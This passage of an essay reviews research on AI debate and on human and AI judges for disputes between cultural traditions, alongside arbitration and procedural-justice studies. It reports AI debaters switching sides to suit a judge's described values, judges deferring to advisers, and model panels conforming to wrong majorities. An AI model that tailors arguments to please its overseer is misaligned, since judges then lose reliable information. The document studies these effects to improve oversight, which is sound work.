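Among the 45 people who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. More than half of them were still wrong, and the rise was not statistically significant on its own. Some of them may have just dropped the false belief and guessed, which would also move the group's accuracy towards 50%. But guessing should have lowered the accuracy of the 47 people who began with the true belief, and theirs rose from 62% to 70%, a difference of only four people.

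The comparison with consultancy is also inconclusive, because the consultancy group started ten points higher, which left it less room to improve, and groups of this size could easily finish nine points apart by chance. In another version, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it. The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the final figure was not reliably better than chance.

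These participants mostly lacked information. In a debate about the flight ban, one debater pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had begun commercial service in 1976. The other, who had not yet seen that speech, argued in the same round, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who had forgotten Concorde, or had never heard of it, needed only to remember or believe that one fact to settle the matter. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, on which people tend to hold weaker beliefs. Their result is good evidence that debate can fill a gap in a judge's knowledge, but weaker evidence that it can change a conviction.

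### AI judges told what to believe

AI models already knew most of the answers, so Carro and colleagues had to give them false beliefs. They did this mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, where they stated a general belief and told the model to answer "authentically from this perspective". After the debate, they told the model to rely only on this belief and the arguments, but allowed it to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

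The table gives each judge's accuracy before and after a debate.

| AI judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

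Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became less accurate after a debate when they started with a false belief. Claude's drop in this test could be chance, but its accuracy fell further, from 14.6% to 5.6%, when the researchers asked a related question after the debate. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate, though both were still wrong at least 70% of the time.

Consultancy affected Claude differently. It raised Claude's accuracy from 11% to 21% when Claude started with a false belief, but lowered it from 92% to 75% when Claude started with a true one. Claude seems to have deferred to the adviser regardless of its initial belief. In a debate, one side always argues for what the judge already believes, and Claude seems to have relied on that side's speech.

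A model assigned a belief is a poor substitute for a person who actually holds it. Carro and colleagues instructed the model both to keep its belief and to abandon it for a good reason, and they acknowledge that some results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions. The facts were also probably in the models' training data, so the debate often repeated information the models had already learned but had been instructed to ignore.

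In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each human judge, using that person's age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs. After debates in which the debaters knew the judge's profile, the imitation judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the humans. However, they gave the same verdict as the person they were imitating only about two-thirds of the time, and GPT-4o without a profile matched people's verdicts just as well. The imitation judges may be good at judging these claims, but their verdicts are unreliable evidence of how real sceptics would decide.

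The weakest AI judges were also sensitive to the order of the speeches. In one test where it started with a true belief, Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, scored 95% when the correct side spoke first and 29% when that side spoke second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect. Anyone using an AI judge in a real dispute could run each debate in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a warning.

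### Voting and discussion

Irving and colleagues' original proposal had one judge, but a dispute could have several. Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 past participants into 72 groups of three, whose members had read the same debate but had never voted together. A simple majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident members raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any human method in the study.

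Weighting votes by confidence has only a small advantage over a simple majority. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the simple majority in 45, the same two-group lead it had before the debate. There is some reason to expect weighting to help, since people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. But when most members of a group began with the false general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time.

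Discussing a debate after reading it barely improved people's accuracy. In groups, reading the debate raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after the discussion it was 62.2%. When one person discussed the debate with two AI judges, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. People became more confident in both settings.

For AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on who was on the panel. Uniform panels were made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a true belief and some with a false one. Diverse panels mixed five models and gave each judge a different personal profile. With seven judges, discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a fall that may be chance. Diverse panels of three also improved, but the evidence for that was weaker. The researchers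 changed the models and the profiles together, so their effects cannot be separated.

When a panel's judges were all copies of one model, they tended to join the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of three, 25% of judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panels had to agree, 54% of minority judges switched to the majority's answer, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. A tribunal with several judges may therefore do better to collect their votes before they discuss the case, at least if the judges are copies of one model.

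### When an opposing argument helps

A human judge may have to review a ruling that an AI system has already drafted. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation with 192 people and questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI model was right on three questions out of four, and participants knew that it was usually right. After talking to it, they were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

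Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it made them defer less to the model. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about three, compared with about five for the other participants. They were also right more often when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

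More time did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Some also received an AI-written list of points to check. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when an opponent helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic then chose whether to agree or disagree. Adding the critic improved the judge by about 7 to 16 points with three of five pairs of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It made no difference with the other two pairs.

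In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view without checking it. For one of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that it had checked for itself fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than its later replies. These differences between the pairs plausibly explain the results, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

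In the dispute over the ancestral field, someone who knows the family's customs would probably be better than an outside judge at noticing that a relative had not consented. The judge could check this against a text or ask another witness. But the judge has nothing to check when deciding whether ancestral land should outweigh a signed deed, so persuasive style could matter more. Style matters even when there is a right answer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports that, in a test with 369 people, rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards whichever side used them.

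### Debaters who know what the judge values

A judge's values can also affect which arguments the debaters make. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied this using 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no agreed answer. They asked four AI models each question several times in different wordings, and kept only the questions on which each model's answers were consistent. They then described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it, and let the model choose which side to argue.

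In one case, a model put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, and the researchers told it that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. In both debate and consultancy, the models often switched to the side that would suit such a judge, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

The effect on a real dispute would depend on whether the other side still had an advocate. In these debates, the second debater had to take the opposite position, so the judge heard both. In consultancy, the judge heard only the side the consultant chose, which was often the one that matched the judge's supposed values. Parties to a dispute can make sure the judge hears both sides by giving each debater a fixed side. But the family's debater could still notice that the judge came from a commercial tradition and argue about the terms of a loan instead of about ancestors.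 That might be good advocacy, but the judge would never hear the family's main reason.

It is unclear whether adapting to the judge wins debates. The AI model that decided them was told to be objective and did not hold the values in the description. The debaters were also more persuasive when they defended their own original view, so switching sides could be a mistake. Adapting to the judge does not always mislead the judge. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges were slightly more accurate when the debaters knew the judges' profiles.

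The 2025 experiment also suggests that arguments may have little effect on the judge's verdict on such questions. In the version where debaters spoke at the same time, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each dilemma, with different pairs of models and with the sides swapped. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a dilemma favored the same answer. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior views played a substantial role. But some dilemmas may have had one side that was easier to defend, and the researchers could not separate these explanations without a right answer.

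### An experiment with outside judges

The COVID-19 and science experiments vary judges' factual beliefs but not their values. Some of the AI judges had a religion or political party in their profile, but they still answered factual questions. Carro and colleagues explain that people's strongest beliefs are often about topics with no agreed answer, where researchers cannot measure accuracy. They plan to study subjective questions separately. A judge who gives ancestral land no weight is therefore unlike any of their participants. Learning about Concorde could correct someone who doubted that supersonic airliners existed, but no fact about the land would correct that judge in the same way.

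An experiment on values could use loan disputes like the one about riba. Each dispute would contain three questions, and the researchers would score them differently.

| Question | Example | How to score it | Likely effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Did the payment arrive after 1 March? | Against the bank's records | All judges improve |
| Application | Under the reading both parties accepted, may the lender keep $300 for its costs? | Against the answers of jurists from that school | Outside judges catch up with insiders |
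| Choice of standard | Should the ban on riba govern the contract? | No right answer, so compare the groups' verdicts | Most of the gap between groups remains |

The last column is a prediction. It follows from the idea that debate supplies premises and the judge weighs them, and the experiment could prove the prediction wrong.

The judges would include people who work in commercial lending, observant Muslims who avoid interest, and outsiders. Genuine outsiders are hard to find for this dispute because most people with a savings account are used to earning interest. The researchers could ask every recruit beforehand how much a religious ban should count against a signed contract, then choose outsiders from several backgrounds. A second set of disputes, about ancestral land, would show whether the results depended on the subject.

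Each judge would answer the questions before and after either a debate, a consultancy, or a plain summary of the same facts and rules. If the summary helped as much as the debate, the judges needed only the information, not an opposing debater. The debaters would swap sides between sessions so that a skilled debater argued for each party equally often.

Accuracy alone would not show whether judges favour one side. Suppose the lender should win half of the cases and the borrower the other half. Before the debate, outside judges decide wrongly in 30% of the cases that the borrower should win and 10% of those that the lender should win. After the debate, these error rates are 20% and 2%. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 89%, but the bias towards the lender, measured as the difference between the two error rates, has only fallen from 20 points to 18.

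For the choice of standard, the researchers could also ask judges how sure they are that the borrower's religion forbids the charge, and how much that should count. If debate works mainly by supplying premises, judges from all three groups should become surer that the religion forbids the charge but hardly change how much weight they give this. If the judges also moved closer together on the weight, debate would be doing more than filling gaps in knowledge. That would be encouraging, but it would not prove that they had moved towards the right weight.

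An unavoidable weakness of the experiment is that researchers cannot assign people a religion at random, so lenders, observant Muslims and outsiders will also differ in education, wealth and experience of contracts. Researchers can assign values to AI judges at random, but prompting a model to hold certain values may produce only role-play. Training copies of one model on ratings from different communities might give a better test, if researchers checked that the copies differed in values and not just in taste in writing.

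It would also need more people than the existing studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent verdicts in each group, where *p* is the average share of verdicts for one side. For a ten-point difference around an even split, that is 400 per group. Testing whether debate narrows the gap between outsiders and insiders by ten points takes about 800 in each of four groups, because the researchers must compare two differences. The main human result in the 2026 debate study came from 92 people.

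## Is a panel that includes insiders better than a single outsider?

An outside judge can learn through debate that a relative never consented to the sale of the family's field, but debate probably can't make the judge care about ancestral land. The parties could instead choose a judge who already knows and cares about such land, or seat several judges with different backgrounds.

### The case for an insider

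The American law professor E. Gary Spitko made the case for insiders in disputes over wills. In *Gone But Not Conforming* (1998), he imagines a mother who leaves her money to the guru who comforted her in old age, and nothing to her children. American law lets people leave their property to almost anyone, but the children can claim that their mother was not of sound mind or that the guru unduly influenced her. These tests are vague, so a judge or jury who finds the gift offensive has wide discretion to strike it down. If there is no earlier will, the money then usually goes to the family.

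Spitko proposed that the mother name an arbitrator in her will to decide any challenge to it. She would pick someone who knew and respected her values, though not necessarily a member of her group. He called this minority-culture arbitration and meant it for anyone whose core religious, political or social values differ substantially from the majority's.

The proposal works best when the question is what the mother wanted. An arbitrator who shares her faith will know whether followers often make large gifts to a guru, while an outsider might take the gift as a sign of confusion. But the children may complain instead that this particular guru manipulated her. An arbitrator who reveres gurus could be slow to see that, and the children had no say in the appointment. Spitko argued that existing federal rules against biased arbitrators protect the children well enough, but those rules mostly cover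 personal and financial ties rather than shared faith.

The children also never agreed to arbitrate. In *Arbitration and Assimilation*, Ware supports the general idea but notes that American arbitration statutes enforced clauses in contracts, not in wills. He suggests that the mother ask her likely heirs to sign arbitration agreements when she writes the will, but children who expect to inherit nothing have little reason to sign.

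### What the public courts could lose

Krotoszynski (1999), in *The New Legal Process*, agreed that members of a group usually understand its customs better than strangers do. But he worried that if minorities took their disputes outside the public courts, judges and jurors would meet them less often and understand them less, and minority litigants who still had to appear in those courts would trust them even less than before.

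Only a public court can try a murder charge, so private arbitration was not an option in the 1990s when several men accused of killing gay men claimed that a sexual advance had provoked them. Krotoszynski compared minority-culture arbitration to bringing back segregated sports leagues because of prejudice in integrated ones. He pointed out that Jackie Robinson helped Americans confront their prejudices by playing in the same league as white players. He did not object to private arbitration as long as its supporters also kept trying to reform the courts.

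In *Judge Not*, Spitko replied that most disputes over wills hold little interest for the public, which loses little when they leave court, while the people involved may gain a lot. He denied wanting a mass exodus from the courts and agreed that public rulings can change minds. His example was a New York court's decision, widely reported in newspapers, to let a lesbian couple adopt the boy they had raised since birth.

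Spitko also thought private arbitration could speed up reform. In many states at the time, only the biological or adoptive mother had full parental rights if a lesbian couple separated. He suggested that couples agree in advance to arbitrate custody under rules that recognised both mothers. This would give reformers a working model to copy, and neighbours would get used to such families.

Neither side measured any of these effects. The working model is less useful if arbitrators keep their awards private, because others can't copy rules they haven't seen. Spitko also acknowledged that most state courts did not treat custody awards as binding. The biggest change for same-sex couples came from a public court in 2015, when the US Supreme Court required every state to allow same-sex marriage. That fits Krotoszynski's view of where reform happens, but it came too late to help a mother who lost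 contact with her child in 1999.

Krotoszynski and Ware disagree in their footnotes about whether people would agree to be judged entirely by members of the other side's group. Krotoszynski assumed that nobody would. Ware answered that people do agree to it in contracts signed before a dispute arises. The rock promoter Bill Graham, for instance, signed a contract with the musician Leon Russell's company that made Russell's union the arbitrator. But in 1981 the California Supreme Court refused to hold Graham to it because the union was too closely identified with Russell's side. In a dispute between two traditions, people may likewise accept the other side's insiders in advance and regret it later, and a court may then release them.

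### When both parties are insiders

This problem is much smaller when both parties belong to the same tradition, as the two Ismaili businessmen in *Jivraj v Hashwani* did. Their 1981 contract to invest in property together required all three arbitrators in any dispute to be respected Ismailis who held high office in the community. In 2008 Hashwani nominated a retired English judge who was not Ismaili, and argued that the requirement broke newer rules against religious discrimination in employment.

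The Court of Appeal agreed with him in 2010. That alarmed arbitral institutions, since the same reasoning threatened their rules about nationality. The Supreme Court reversed in 2011, holding that arbitrators are not employees of the parties, because they must decide independently and do not take the parties' instructions. Most of the judges added that the requirement would have been justified even if the employment rules had applied. Ismailis had their own tradition of settling disputes, and the two men could reasonably want arbitrators who shared it, although English law governed their contract.

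An Ismaili tribunal might still have favoured whichever man had the higher standing in the community. But both men accepted that risk when they signed, and the disinherited children never agreed to any such risk.

### One insider for each side

When parties come from different traditions, each can put its own insider on the panel. At the International Court of Justice, a state without a judge of its own can appoint an ad hoc judge, who has a full vote. The main reason for allowing this is equality, because a judge who comes from the other state does not have to step aside. Supporters add that states will trust the court more if someone on the bench understands their law and outlook.

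Elihu Lauterpacht, whom Bosnia appointed as an ad hoc judge in its genocide case against Yugoslavia, said in 1993 that such a judge should decide impartially, but should also make sure that the other judges had fully appreciated every relevant argument for the appointing state. In practice, judges have voted for their own state or the state that appointed them about nine times in ten.

When parties choose judges, some of those judges will work for the party that chose them. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, gives examples. When the United States and Britain arbitrated the boundary of Alaska in 1903, one of the American appointees was the serving Secretary of War, and President Theodore Roosevelt wrote privately to the American members about the result he wanted. More than a century later, in a boundary case between Croatia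 and Slovenia, the Slovenian arbitrator was allegedly recorded discussing the tribunal's secret deliberations with Slovenia's side. Such scandals are weak evidence of how most appointees behave.

It is hard to tell from real cases whether being appointed by a party biases an arbitrator, because each party looks for an arbitrator who already agrees with it. An arbitrator who votes for the party that appointed them may be following views they already held or showing loyalty to that party. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used an experiment to isolate the effect of loyalty. They gave professional arbitrators a short description of an imaginary case, randomly varied who had supposedly appointed each one, and asked how the parties should share the costs of the arbitration.

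*Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Wolters Kluwer's summary of the experiment, reports that participants who believed a party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay than those who did not know who had appointed them. There were 266 participants. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error would be roughly 12 points either way, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 20 points.

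Rogers cites the arbitration researcher Susan Franck's objection that filling in a survey for half an hour is very different from living with a case for two or three years. Rogers adds that other biases, such as sympathy for the weaker party, might offset loyalty in a real case. Arbitrators also have a lot of discretion over costs, and loyalty may matter less where the law is clearer. The experiment measured individual arbitrators, so it can't show how much their loyalty changes a whole tribunal's decision.

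The participants had no cultural tie to either party, so their bias came entirely from the appointment. This suggests that an insider may favor the party who appointed them out of both shared values and loyalty. Concealing who made the appointment could reduce the loyalty, but in the riba dispute, an arbitrator who was the only observant Muslim on the tribunal would easily guess which party had chosen them.

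### What dissents reveal

Albert Jan van den Berg found that almost every dissent by a party-appointed arbitrator in an investment case favoured the party that had appointed the dissenter. Puig, in an earlier study of his own, looked at all separate opinions by party-appointed arbitrators, which are often dissents, and found that about 65% favoured the appointing party. The rest did not clearly favour either side.

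Rogers objects that both researchers counted every separate opinion as a dissent, including those that accepted the result and disagreed over a small point. Tribunals were unanimous in 78% of the cases in one sample and about 84% in the other, so most appointees of losing parties did not publicly object. Some may have stayed silent to protect their careers. Anton Strezhnev found that arbitrators who had dissented were later appointed less often as tribunal president, though no less often by parties.

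The dissents are good evidence that appointees lean towards their own side, but they also make the lean look stronger than it is. An appointee can dissent against their own side only if the other appointee also votes against theirs, because otherwise the two agree and form the majority. Suppose that, in close cases, each appointee backs their own side 80% of the time and the two vote independently. Both back their own sides in 64% of those cases, and the one who loses the president's vote dissents in favour of their appointer. Both vote against their own sides in 4%, and one of them dissents against their appointer. About 94% of the appointees' dissents (64 out of 68) would then favour the appointer, even though each appointee votes for the other side 20% of the time.

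### Who holds the deciding vote

Spitko thought the usual tribunal, with one appointee from each side and an outsider presiding, was well suited to disputes between cultures. He gave the example of a gay man whom a male subordinate accuses of sexual harassment. The accused man could choose an arbitrator who is comfortable with gay sexuality, and that arbitrator would help select the third member. The panel would then be less likely to condemn behaviour that it would excuse between a man and a woman.

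However, if both appointees vote for their own sides, the president decides the case, and the parties pay three arbitrators for one arbitrator's decision. In the riba dispute, the lender's appointee might allow the full $1,500 charge, the borrower's appointee nothing, and the president $700. Neither appointee can form a majority without the president, and many arbitration rules let the president decide alone if there is no majority.

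Even when the two appointees' votes cancel out, the insiders can change the result by persuading the president. In the earlier example of the family and the company, the company won 65 disputes out of 100 instead of 50 because the judge recognised only 60% of rightful spoken claims. If the family's appointee explains what counts as a solemn promise in the family's tradition, and the president then recognises 80% of those claims, the company's wins fall to 55.

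An expert witness could give the same explanation without having a vote, but would not be in the room when the arbitrators deliberate, so a misunderstanding that first comes up there may go uncorrected. Rogers therefore wants to treat party-appointed arbitrators as a kind of devil's advocate, who challenges a group before it settles on a view too quickly. This only works if the president listens, and an appointee who argues every point for one side will soon have little influence. But a party that appoints someone more open-minded risks facing a partisan on the other side. The arbitrator Juan Fernández-Armesto compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would do better with impartial appointees but neither dares to be the first to appoint one.

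Some critics would end party appointment altogether. The arbitrator Jan Paulsson called it a moral hazard, and the Netherlands removed it from its model investment treaty. But 79% of respondents to a 2017 survey by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner said party appointment gave parties more confidence in the process. If an institution chose all three arbitrators, none would owe their place to a party, but they might all come from the same profession and share its assumptions.

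### What more judges can correct

The American judge Benjamin Cardozo, whom Krotoszynski quotes, believed that the "eccentricities of judges balance one another". Whether they do depends on how much the judges have in common. The first section gave the expected squared error of an average award when judges share a lean of *b* and their other errors are independent. If those errors have a variance of *s*² and a correlation of *c* (0 if they are independent, 1 if all the judges make the same mistakes), the figure for *K* judges is

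*b*² + (*s*²/*K*)(1 + (*K* − 1)*c*).

The correlation affects the variance of the average because the variance of a sum includes *K* terms of *s*², one for each judge, and *K*(*K* − 1) terms of *cs*², one for each ordered pair of different judges. Dividing the sum's variance by *K*² gives the variance of the average.

The table uses a shared lean of $400 and other errors with a standard deviation of $500. In thousands of dollars, *b* is 0.4 and *s*² is 0.25.

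| Number of judges | Squared error if *c* = 0 | Squared error if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

If the judges' errors are independent apart from their shared lean, going from one judge to nine reduces the squared error from 0.41 to 0.19, so a typical miss falls from about $640 to $430. Adding more judges can't reduce the squared error below 0.16, because they all share the lean. If they also share half of their other errors (*c* = 0.5), the limit is about 0.29.

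A panel can reduce *b*, the average of its members' leans, only if those leans differ. Suppose the lender's insider would award $900 too much, the borrower's insider $900 too little, and the outside president $400 too much. Their average lean is about $133, and if their other errors are independent, the squared error of their average award is about 0.10. Three outsiders like the president would have a squared error of 0.24, even though each is less biased than either insider.

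This benefit depends on the insiders leaning about equally in opposite directions, which nobody can guarantee. If the borrower's insider leaned only $300 the other way, the squared error would be 0.19. If the parties still disagree about whether the ban on riba applies at all, a mixed panel will produce a compromise, but the formula can't show that the compromise is more accurate.

Tribunals also vote instead of averaging. If the two insiders are always on opposite sides of the president, the middle award is the president's, and the squared error is 0.41, the same as with the president alone. Averaging would give the insiders more influence, but it would also reward exaggeration, because the lender's appointee could raise the award by $500 by asking for $1,500 more.

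### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough that anyone can assemble a large panel. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) used 16 small open-weight models to test how much this helps. The models judged whether answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct. They could see the right answer, so the task was closer to checking a record than to weighing two traditions.

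The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time over 64,824 verdicts. The researchers formed all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges and took a majority vote. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 percentage points, or about 39 verdicts. The gain is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12 points, so the panel may not be better. Seven of the ten panels did worse than Phi-4 alone.

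If the members of the best panel had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. Laddha and colleagues attribute the shortfall to correlation between the judges' errors, the same term that appears in the formula above. The strongest judges tended to fail on the same questions, so there was often no majority to outvote the mistake. Some of these shared failures may not have been mistakes, because the program that marked the verdicts could occasionally misread an answer. Two of the three models on the best panel were versions of Phi-4, which probably made their errors more alike.

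Letting the models discuss their verdicts did not help either. No group did better than its strongest member working alone, and a model that confidently gave a wrong verdict could persuade another to abandon a right one.

Judges with different weaknesses might make a better panel, but choosing them would require knowing in advance which judge fails on which questions. Developers could try to find this out by testing candidates on sample disputes that insiders from both traditions had already judged. Picking models from different companies would be easier but may not provide enough variety, since the seven reward models in Elle's study tended to match the opinions of the same social groups.

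## When do the parties accept an outsider's verdict, and is that worth a loss of accuracy?

Debates and mixed panels may improve a verdict, but the dispute over the field ends only if the losing side complies with the verdict. A family that thinks the judge had no right to rule on its ancestors' land may keep farming it.

### Two against one

The American political scientist Martin Shapiro began *Courts* (1981) with two people who cannot settle a quarrel and ask a third for help. He thought this arrangement appealed to common sense almost everywhere but was unstable, because as soon as the third person decides for one side, the loser sees two against one.

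Shapiro saw consent as the basic protection against a loser's complaint that the judge and the winner were in league. In early Roman procedure, as he described it, the parties had to agree on both the rule for their dispute and the judge, so the loser had helped to choose both. Modern courts replace consent to the rule with law, and consent to the judge with public office. Many losers find these poor substitutes, and Shapiro thought this was one reason real judges so often look for compromises.

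Stone Sweet's *Judicialization and the Construction of Governance* similarly distinguishes consensual dispute resolution, where both sides choose to go to the third party, from the compulsory kind, where one side can start the process against the other's will. Arbitration has features of both. The lender and borrower consent when they sign the contract, but by the time they quarrel, one of them may want to get out of arbitration.

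An outside judge starts with the advantage of belonging to neither party's side, but may lose it after the verdict. If a Swiss arbitrator upholds the $1,500 charge, the borrower may decide that bankers and Swiss lawyers were on the same side all along. He would be more likely to accept the verdict if he had agreed to the rule behind it as well as to the arbitrator. He doesn't dispute the rule for deciding the date of the payment, and he may have accepted a particular school's reading of riba. But he has agreed to no rule for deciding whether the ban on riba should govern the contract. At most, he has agreed to let the arbitrator decide.

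### Being heard

The best-known early experiments on what makes losers more willing to accept a verdict are in *Procedural Justice* (1975), by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. In one of them, students ran rival companies in a business game, and the experimenters accused one team of spying on the other. In some trials each side had its own lawyer, and in others a single investigator working for the judge presented the evidence for both. The students were more satisfied with the procedure and the verdict when they had their own lawyer, whether they won or lost.

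Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning the chance to choose and present one's own evidence. They thought people would let someone else decide if they kept control over the process, mainly because presenting evidence helps produce a fair result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tested that explanation by setting students work targets. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. People apparently value a hearing partly as a sign of respect.

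The psychologist Tom Tyler looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who felt that the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, even after Tyler controlled for how favorable their outcomes were. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate also reported breaking the law less often.

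Compliance is harder to study than opinion. Lind and colleagues (1993) followed litigants whom US federal courts had sent to non-binding arbitration. They could reject the award and ask for a trial, but those who thought the hearing was fair were more likely to accept the award. In small-claims cases in Maine, Craig McEwen and Richard Maiman (1981) found that defendants paid in full in 70.6% of cases that ended in a mediated agreement and 33.8% of cases decided by a judge. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of consent, because people willing to pay are also more likely to reach an agreement.

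Most of the field evidence has the same problem, since someone who already trusts the courts may both obey the law and remember being treated well. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep (2017) reviewed research, mainly on policing, and concluded that it had not yet shown that fair treatment causes people to comply. The experiments do show cause and effect, but they mostly measure opinions, and the students in them had little to lose. There is therefore strong evidence that a hearing makes a verdict feel fairer, but weaker evidence that it makes losers pay.

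### Does this work across cultures?

A hearing can't easily make up for an outside judge's lack of standing, because some people value a hearing more than others. Lind and colleagues (1978) found that students in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany all preferred adversarial procedures, in which each side presents its own case, although French and German judges traditionally do more of the questioning themselves. But when Leung and Lind (1986) compared American students with Chinese students in Hong Kong, only the Americans clearly preferred the adversarial procedure.

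In four studies, Joel Brockner and colleagues (2001) found that having little say in a decision bothered people less in countries such as China, where unequal power is more widely accepted, than in countries such as the United States. A hearing seems to help in many places, though by different amounts. The choice of procedure may therefore also favour one party, since a debate between advocates could seem fair to the lender but like a public quarrel to the borrower.

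These studies compare people judged within their own societies. When the judge is an outsider, the parties may also not feel that they share a community with the judge. Yuen Huo and colleagues (1996) interviewed employees who had been in conflict with a supervisor from a different ethnic group. Employees who identified with the organisation as a whole cared mostly about how the supervisor had treated them. Those who identified mainly with their own ethnic group cared more about whether they got what they wanted. Tyler and colleagues (1998) found a similar difference between disputes within and across cultural boundaries.

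If this holds for judges, courtesy and a full hearing will gain less acceptance for an outside judge than for an insider, and the least from the most committed members of a tradition. However, these employees were not randomly assigned to their supervisors or their loyalties, so some other difference between them may explain the result.

An experiment in Mali provides better evidence in favor of outsiders. Nomikos (2019), in *Perceptions of Bias and Local Level Peacekeeping*, found that United Nations peacekeepers increased cooperation between groups more than domestic security forces or French soldiers did. He attributes this to a belief that the UN was relatively unbiased. The French were also outsiders, but France had once ruled Mali and was fighting a war there, so being foreign was apparently not enough. Peacekeepers, however, enforce order and do not rule on whose standard is right.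 A closer test would give people from two traditions the same award with the same reasons, change only the judge's stated background, and count how many losers paid the award with real money.

### Why a friend's warning is easier to believe

In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues against the neutral outsider for reasons that do not depend on culture. He considers mediators, who cannot impose a settlement and have to persuade the parties to accept one. They often do this by warning one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. The warning is useful only if the listener believes it, and a mediator who wants only peace has a reason to give it whether or not it is true.

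A simplified version of Kydd's model, with invented figures, shows the mediator's incentives. Suppose the borrower can end the dispute by offering the lender $700, or he can refuse. If he refuses, the lender may sue, and the borrower will then have to pay the $700 anyway. A mediator has found out how likely the lender is to sue. One type of mediator counts a lawsuit as a loss of $2,000 and does not care who gets the money. Another type counts a lawsuit as the same loss but sides with the borrower, so it also counts every dollar he pays the lender as a loss. The table gives each mediator's expected loss if the borrower believes what the mediator tells him.

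| Mediator | Chance that the lender would sue | Loss after warning the borrower | Loss after reassuring him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only peace | 10% | $0 | $200 |
| Wants only peace | 80% | $0 | $1,600 |
| Sides with the borrower | 10% | $700 | $270 |
| Sides with the borrower | 80% | $700 | $2,160 |

The mediator who wants only peace does better by giving the warning whether or not the lender is likely to sue. The borrower can work this out, so he learns nothing from the warning. The mediator on his side would warn him only when the lender was likely to sue, so he has reason to believe the warning. Kydd also found a limit to how partisan the mediator can usefully be. A mediator who is too partisan would encourage the borrower to hold out even when the borrower, if he knew the facts, would prefer to pay.

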